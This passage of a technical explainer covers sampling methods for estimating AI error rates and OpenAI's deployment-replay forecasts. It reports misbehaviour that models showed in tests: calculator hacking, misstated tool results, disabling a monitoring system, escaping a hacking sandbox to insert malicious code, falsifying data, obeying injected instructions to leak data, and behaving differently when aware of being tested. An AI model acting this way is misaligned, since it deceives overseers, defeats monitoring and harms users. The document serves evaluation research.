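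Confidence-guided sampling found more errors than random sampling but gave a less precise estimate. Its squared error was 1.2 to 7 times that of random sampling across the five combinations. A version that used both confidence and distance from the training data was more precise than random sampling for three combinations and less precise for two. It found roughly two to nine times as many errors as random sampling.

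The same researchers compared eight methods in *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024). They used nine image classifiers and two networks that predict a car's steering angle, with budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. These are the average numbers of errors found with 200 labels when confidence guided the choice:

| Method | MNIST (digits) | CIFAR10 (10 kinds of object) | CIFAR100 (100 kinds) |
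|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sampling | 15 | 57 | 78 |
| Strata with Neyman allocation | 38 | 79 | 109 |
| DeepEST | 81 | 109 | 136 |
| Unequal probabilities (Hansen-Hurwitz) | 70 | 107 | 144 |

Stratified sampling with Neyman allocation was among the three best methods for estimating accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons. Sampling with unequal probabilities was best at finding errors, ranking in the top three in 10 of 12 comparisons against 8 for DeepEST, and was also the best compromise between the two aims. Most methods did not differ significantly in how well they estimated accuracy, but DeepEST and a two-stage method that first picks a stratum according to its risk did worse. The later study therefore weakens the earlier claim that DeepEST's estimates are about as precise as those of other methods.

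The two-stage method failed in the way the 1.4% example suggests. Its estimate jumped whenever labelling revealed an error that the network had made with high confidence, and for some networks the estimate was more accurate with 50 labels than with 800.

On this evidence, the pump team should use stratified sampling when it only has to decide whether to release a detector, and sample with unequal probabilities when it also wants to collect errors for retraining. But the classifiers in these two studies got between 1% and 43% of their images wrong, so the results may not apply to a detector that is wrong once in 1,000 records.

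### Language models

Several groups have since adapted these methods to language models. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) applied the DeepSample methods to DistilBERT, a small language model, on three collections of texts labelled by sentiment. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) is a larger replication that covers 17 models for detecting duplicated code, security flaws or signs of poor maintenance.

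In the replication, the best estimates came from two stratified designs that spread their strata across the whole range of risk. For security flaws, with 200 labels, their typical error was about 3 percentage points, only slightly better than random sampling's 3.4. DeepEST guided by confidence found 95 wrong answers where random sampling found 77, but its estimate was off by 8.5 points. This makes it a poor choice for a team that needs an accurate estimate, though it may suit one that mainly wants failures to study.

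Researchers disagree about whether to weight examples individually. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used one language model to choose which texts to label when testing another, which was sometimes ten times larger. They weighted each text to correct for this selection. Across four classification tasks, the median error of the estimate was 32% lower than with random sampling. By repeatedly resampling the weighted results, they also estimated the size of this error from a single run, which is useful because a real team tests only once. Their approximate 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time.

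Wrong labels caused one clear failure. On a set of film reviews, the method did worse than random sampling until the researchers removed the 136 reviews whose labels had the lowest probability under the model. About two-thirds of those labels were wrong. A method that favours examples the model probably got wrong also favours mislabelled examples, so a second reviewer should check every apparent error.

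*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that weighting questions individually did no better than random sampling when models wrote out full answers. The smaller model that guided the selection was often confident about questions that were difficult for the larger one. Those questions were unlikely to be selected, so they had very large weights when they were.

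Liu and colleagues returned to stratified sampling. They had the smaller model answer each question ten times, sorted the questions into five strata by how much the answers differed in meaning, and used the level of agreement to approximate Neyman allocation. Their formula adds a constant that keeps the sampling rates of any two strata within a factor of about 1.7 of each other. On four benchmarks, the method matched the precision of random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, for example 144 instead of 200. The saving is modest, but the method seems much less likely to go badly wrong.

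These studies mostly concern models that fail fairly often, while *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) addresses models that are nearly always right. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million random tests. The proposed method starts with a small number of tests, learns which kinds of input tend to cause failures, and concentrates later tests there. It then weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For models with error rates of 0.01% to 0.1%, it gives standard errors of about 1% of the estimated rate. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4. Unlike forecasts from the highest scores, this method counts actual failures, but it too can concentrate only on kinds of failure that its early tests reveal.

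### When the weighted estimate is wrong

Weighting cannot correct for a stratum with no tests. If none of the team's normal records came from high-speed running, which makes up 2% of production, the false-alarm rate at high speed could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the overall error rate could be anything from 0.1% to 2.1%. Leaving out fault B would barely widen the range for the overall rate, but the number of missed cages could be anything from none to all six a year.

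The production shares may also be wrong or out of date. If pumps start and stop twice as often in summer, and records of starts and stops rise from 5% to 10% of production, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.10% to 0.18% with no change in the detector. The team can recalculate the estimate in minutes, but only if it has kept the error rate for each stratum and not just the total.

For rare faults, the share is often the least certain number in the calculation. Suppose the team knows the rate of fault B only from three events in six months. The 95% interval for the true rate then runs from 1.2 to 17.5 events a year, so at a miss rate of 20% the detector could miss anywhere from 0.25 to 3.5 a year. When two independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances roughly add:

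relative variance of Wp ≈ relative variance of W + relative variance of p

Here the relative variance is about 1/3 for the share, which is estimated from three events, and 0.04 for the miss rate, which is estimated from 100 tests. The share therefore accounts for nearly 90% of the uncertainty. Staging another hundred cracked cages would barely narrow the range, but searching old maintenance reports for more real cases could narrow it considerably.

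Very unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the 1,000 draws in the earlier example, it is only 110. If the team's guess about which records were suspicious turned out to be useless, the 1,000 labels would be about as informative as 110 random ones. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily measurement system that reports the effective sample size with each confidence interval and can also correct for labelling errors. The pump team could easily add the effective sample size to its own reports.

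Finally, designed cases may not represent their stratum, partly because they may cover operating conditions in different proportions from production. Suppose the team ran 50 of its 100 fault B cases at high speed, and the detector missed 18 of those but only 2 of the 50 at other speeds. If 2% of real cage cracks occur at high speed, the weighted miss rate is 0.02 × 36% + 0.98 × 4%, or 4.6%. The estimated number of missed cages then falls from 1.2 a year to about 0.3. Dividing fault B into strata by speed corrects this error.

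Finer strata do not help if a sawn crack is easier to detect than a natural one. The interval of 13% to 29% for the miss rate reflects only random variation in which staged cages ended up in the test. It would be just as narrow if the detector missed half of all real cracks.

### Reporting a range for a hand-made test set

Engineers often build test sets by choosing cases that look difficult or interesting. Nobody knows the probability that such a case was selected, so its result cannot be weighted by the inverse of that probability. Many production records had no chance of selection because the engineer never thought of them. Adding more cases chosen in the same way does not help. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) points out that more observations reduce sampling uncertainty but do not correct an unrepresentative picture of how people use a system.

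A team can still sort hand-picked cases into strata and weight them by production share, but this assumes that the cases are typical of their stratum, and the engineer probably chose them because they were not. The team can state its assumptions and report the range of results that each allows. Suppose recordings of pumps starting or stopping make up 5% of production. An engineer picks 200 of these that seem likely to cause false alarms, and the detector flags 40 of them, or 20%.

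| Assumption about the hand-picked recordings | False alarms when starting or stopping, as a share of all records |
|---|---|
| None | 0% to 5% |
| They are at least as difficult as the average start or stop | 0% to 1% |
| In addition, at least a tenth of all starts and stops are equally difficult | 0.1% to 1% |
| They are typical | 1% |

The assumption in the second row is easy to defend if the engineer was looking for difficult recordings. The third row's assumption needs some evidence, and the last row's is almost certainly wrong. Even under the third, there could be anywhere from 1,000 to 10,000 false alarms a month.

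A small random sample would replace most of these assumptions. If the team checked 300 randomly chosen starts and stops and found 5 false alarms, the 95% interval for false alarms from starts and stops would be 0.03% to 0.19% of all records. The hand-picked recordings would still help the team find out what sets off the false alarms.

The team can't get a random sample of real cases of fault B, so it has to report a range based on different evidence. If real cracks are as easy to detect as staged ones, the detector will miss about 1.2 cages a year. If the team relies only on its three real cases and the detector catches all of them, the miss rate could still be as high as 63%, or 3.8 cages a year. Both estimates assume that six cages crack each year, which is uncertain. A plant manager deciding whether to keep the old vibration alarm alongside the new detector should see both estimates.

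## Testing language models with written prompts and replayed conversations

The pump team can estimate its production error rate because its records fall into a few strata with known shares. A chatbot's users may ask about anything, so its developers can't list all the strata, let alone say how common each one is. They have three main kinds of test to choose from:

- Written or generated scenarios are designed data. For example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research.
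- Hard production prompts, such as OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, are selected production data.
- Replayed conversations, in which a new model writes the next reply, come close to a representative sample.

In its safety report on GPT-5.6 (2026), OpenAI used all three to compare the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5. Each cell gives the share of replies that broke the content rules, first for GPT-5.5 and then for GPT-5.6 Sol:

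| Test | Sexual content | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated conversations with simulated users | – | 18.0% → 0.9% | 13.2% → 14.4% |
| Hard production prompts | 5.6% → 5.2% | – | 8.3% → 5.5% |
| Replayed random conversations | 0.05% → 0.07% | 0.03% → 0.02% | No significant change |

As with GPT-5.5's harassment figures, the rates for difficult conversations are much higher than those for ordinary ones, here by a factor of about 50 to 600. The two rates can also change in different directions. On sexual content, the new model did slightly better on the hard prompts, but the replay predicted 40% more violations. Both results could be right, because a model can improve on the hardest requests while getting worse on ordinary ones. The replay result is also uncertain because OpenAI used a loose significance threshold of 10% and did not correct for testing several categories.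 One of the two changes in the bottom row could therefore be due to chance.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI calls its replay method Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
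2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automatic audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model that labels replies. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behaviour.
5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real replies and compare the results with the forecast.

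The sample is close to representative, so the results don't need to be weighted. The fifth step lets anyone with the data check whether the test predicted what it was supposed to. Developers rarely do this check with hard prompts or written scenarios.

Williams and colleagues tried the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, 11 were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment, and 9 concerned the model's conduct, such as misstating what a tool had returned or claiming to work in the background.

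The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the production results. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but after the model's release. They made all the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

### How accurate the forecasts were

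The simplest prediction is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Hard prompts existed for nine kinds of content, which gave 27 comparisons over three releases. The production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 behaviours, replay correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

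The gap between 92% and 54% comes from only five cases. In three of those, the hard prompts for extremism produced no failures with either model, so they predicted no change. A fixed test set stops being informative once models pass all of it, but a new set of prompts could fix this. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, replay was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

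Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the rates they later measured. These are six of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Previous model in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
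| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The last forecast, for calculator hacking, was badly wrong. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. Replay predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

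OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the models. For GPT-5.4, replay gave better estimates than the hard prompts for six of the nine kinds of content. The count had been eight, but after seeing the results, the team found and corrected a mistake in how it had calculated the hard-prompt estimates. Because of that correction, Williams and colleagues do not treat the remaining advantage as confirmed, even though it is statistically significant (p = 0.047).

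Replay did less well against a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate had changed less.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the larger changes, which matter most for a release decision, but nobody knows before release which rates will change. Selecting the larger changes afterwards also favours replay, because a prediction of "no change" is then always wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay's own median error is a factor of about 1.5, so it could hardly do well on the rates that stayed nearly the same. A developer should probably investigate a large predicted change and give little weight to a small one.

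The audit for unlisted behaviours has succeeded on one real case, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. OpenAI would have found it before release if it had run the audit. This was an easy case, though, because calculator hacking was the most common misbehaviour of any model in the study. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. Assuming the audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, this rules out new behaviours with a rate above about 3 in 100,000.

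### Separating prompt errors from simulation errors

A forecast can be wrong because users send the new model different messages, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another replay after release, in which GPT-5.4 wrote new replies in its own production conversations. The forecast error is then the product of two ratios:

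forecast / production = (forecast / second replay) × (second replay / production)

The first ratio has the same model and simulation in both parts, so it measures the effect of using older conversations. The second ratio has conversations from the same period in both parts and only the conditions differ, so it measures the effect of the simulation. The two errors can partly cancel if they are in opposite directions.

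The largest errors came mainly from the simulation, which is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation but cannot know in advance what users will write. With a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The simulation must therefore have made the calculator-hacking forecast too low by a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the production system. OpenAI has since fixed that software.

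The second replay needs data from after release, but a developer can run a similar check earlier by replaying the old model on its own conversations. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misconduct. It then based its predictions for GPT-5.6 Sol on the difference between a replay with each model, so that any error common to both would cancel.

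This adjustment improves the harassment forecast for GPT-5.4. Replay gave rates of 37.6 per 100,000 for the old model and 36.5 for the new one, while the production rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Multiplying the old production rate by the ratio of the new replay rate to the old one gives 54.4, which is much closer to 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, however, the adjustment makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the production rate was 110.

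Older conversations caused smaller errors, but newer ones would probably have been better. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes to the model's standing instructions rather than from users.

OpenAI changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 against production. Improving the method was reasonable, but it left the GPT-5.4 results as the main blind test of the forecasts.

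### Evaluation awareness

A language model may recognise that an input is a test rather than real use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it in two main ways. They gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about grading or oversight.

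| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 29% |
| Scenarios that tempt a model to scheme | 99.99% | 62% |

In each of the six groups of traditional tests, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests. It seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. These cues are like the motor hum that gave away the pump team's test rig, except that the model can use them without having been trained on the collection. The real conversations it mistook for tests were often from students with homework or users trying out the chatbot.

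Awareness biases a test if the model behaves differently when it recognises one. Let a be the share of runs in which the model is aware of the test. The measured rate of misbehaviour is

measured rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it is unaware of being tested and in 1% when it is aware. If it is aware in 80% of the test runs, the measured rate of misbehavior is 2.8%. In production, where the model has little reason to suspect a test, the rate would be close to 10%.

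OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that its model o3 sometimes remarked in its reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that these remarks affected how often it misbehaved. The share of alignment-test runs with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of training, although that stage included no alignment tasks.

The bias can be in either direction. A model may behave well because it expects someone to check, or carelessly because it takes the setting for a harmless exercise. It may also misjudge what the test rewards, for example by assuming that it should follow a dangerous instruction. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes how a model may deliberately score low on tests of dangerous abilities to hide what it can do. It probably matters less if a model recognises a mathematics competition, unless it has a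 reason to aim for a particular score.

Discarding runs in which the model mentions a test does not reliably remove the bias, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, which tempts a model to falsify a log, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of runs with an intermediate version of o3 to 2.7% with the released version, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the released model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing about the grader.

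In the table, real and replayed conversations match closely when GPT-5.2 continues its own earlier conversations. A new model continuing another model's conversations may notice more, especially if it uses tools.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session to read files, run programs and contact other services. To replay the session exactly, a developer would have to restore everything those tools touched. Giving an untested model access to the live systems would be easier, but the model might delete files that the test is meant to protect.

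Williams and colleagues instead had another language model write the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used its coding agent, Codex. The simulator had four aids:

- It could read the original session, so that it could give the same response to the same call and reproduce temporary failures.
- It could run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time.
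- It could look up real responses to similar calls in other sessions.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a language-model judge the shared beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated. A judge that could not tell them apart would pick the simulated ending as the real one about 50% of the time. This judge picked it in 11.6% of cases when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. The researchers had improved the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so the test was reasonably fair, but a better judge might find differences this one missed.

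In later replays, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, picked the simulated ending over the real one 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. It therefore picked the real ending in about 57% of the Astra pairs, slightly better than guessing.

To test Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks. It found 34 cases of seriously unwanted conduct, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than GPT-5.6 Sol.

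OpenAI considers the judge's results more informative than the 0.76%, because several models produced the original sessions. That is a fair objection to comparing 9.6% with 0.76%, but it does not explain why Astra showed awareness more than three times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in the same replays. Some of Astra's better conduct could still be a response to the test, even in runs where its reasoning did not mention one. Replay reduces evaluation awareness compared with traditional tests, but developers need to measure that awareness again for each new model.

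The method has had one partial check against real coding work. Replay predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when its employees began using the new model.

### Privacy and access

Replay depends on private conversations. OpenAI automatically removes names and other identifying details, publishes only totals, and uses conversations only from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. In the main study, Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations held through other companies' software, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply only to the rest. People probably use temporary chats for more sensitive subjects, so the rates for those subjects could be too low.

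Outside researchers normally cannot see production data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute called WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with production rates.

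WildChat worked better than its age would suggest. For the three models in the main study, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production conversations. Tests with WildChat also identified which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the production rate, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages.

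Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose much more for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain, because the grader needs the reasoning to know how uncertain the model was.

The method is weakest for work with tools. For the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as misstating tool results, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. This is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.6 for all misconduct, so the two figures presumably come from different calculations. The errors were also significantly larger on a second measure, which allows for chance variation in rare events. They are fairly clearly due to the short conversations in the WildChat sample, about two-thirds of which had no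 more than two user messages and 3% of which consisted of a single greeting.

Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. They compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models through long, generated conversations about deception, resistance to oversight and similar dangers. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

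The rankings from everyday chats and staged dangerous situations agree surprisingly closely. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is correct. Everyday failures may reflect a general tendency that also determines how a model acts when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case neither ranking reveals much about rare and dangerous behaviour. Comparing WildChat with only Petri's most serious measures would help to decide between these explanations.

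There are other reasons for caution. Sheahan and Carroll had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from the models' release dates, and an OpenAI model judged its own company's models alongside competitors'. The order hardly changed when o3 was the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Why designed tests remain necessary

If a model fails disastrously in one conversation in 10 million, a replay of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a failure. A developer would need to replay about 30 million to have a 95% chance of including one, and would then have to find it among the harmless replies that the grader flagged by mistake. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for the oversampling,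 but this helps only if the old conversations contain something that sets off the failure.

A designed scenario can start by putting a model in a dangerous situation that few ordinary conversations would create. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's report, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it more explicitly. Its actions included attempts to insert malicious code into other people's software.

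These figures do not show how often Astra would do this in real use. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacked only when it had recognised a simulation, the result would be much less worrying.

In one scenario run by Apollo Research, another outside tester, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Repeating a scenario thousands of times can measure even a low rate precisely. But the news publication Transformer quotes Apollo's warning that, given how often Astra recognised tests, little misbehaviour is not strong evidence of good alignment.

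Replay also works poorly for conversations that depend on the model's earlier replies. It tests one reply at a time, so it cannot show a user becoming dependent on a chatbot over 50 messages. Early experiments with several replies in a row did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned average rates. For long conversations about mental health and self-harm, OpenAI still uses simulated users who respond to what the model writes.

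New uses are the hardest case for replay because there are no earlier conversations to replay. After its agents sought contact with one another, OpenAI built a simulated message board containing instructions to leak private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI repeatedly revised the board to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate doesn't predict how often agents would do this in real use. Once people have used such agents for a few months, OpenAI can replay real sessions to find out how often agents come across messages like these and whether they respond as they did in the simulation.
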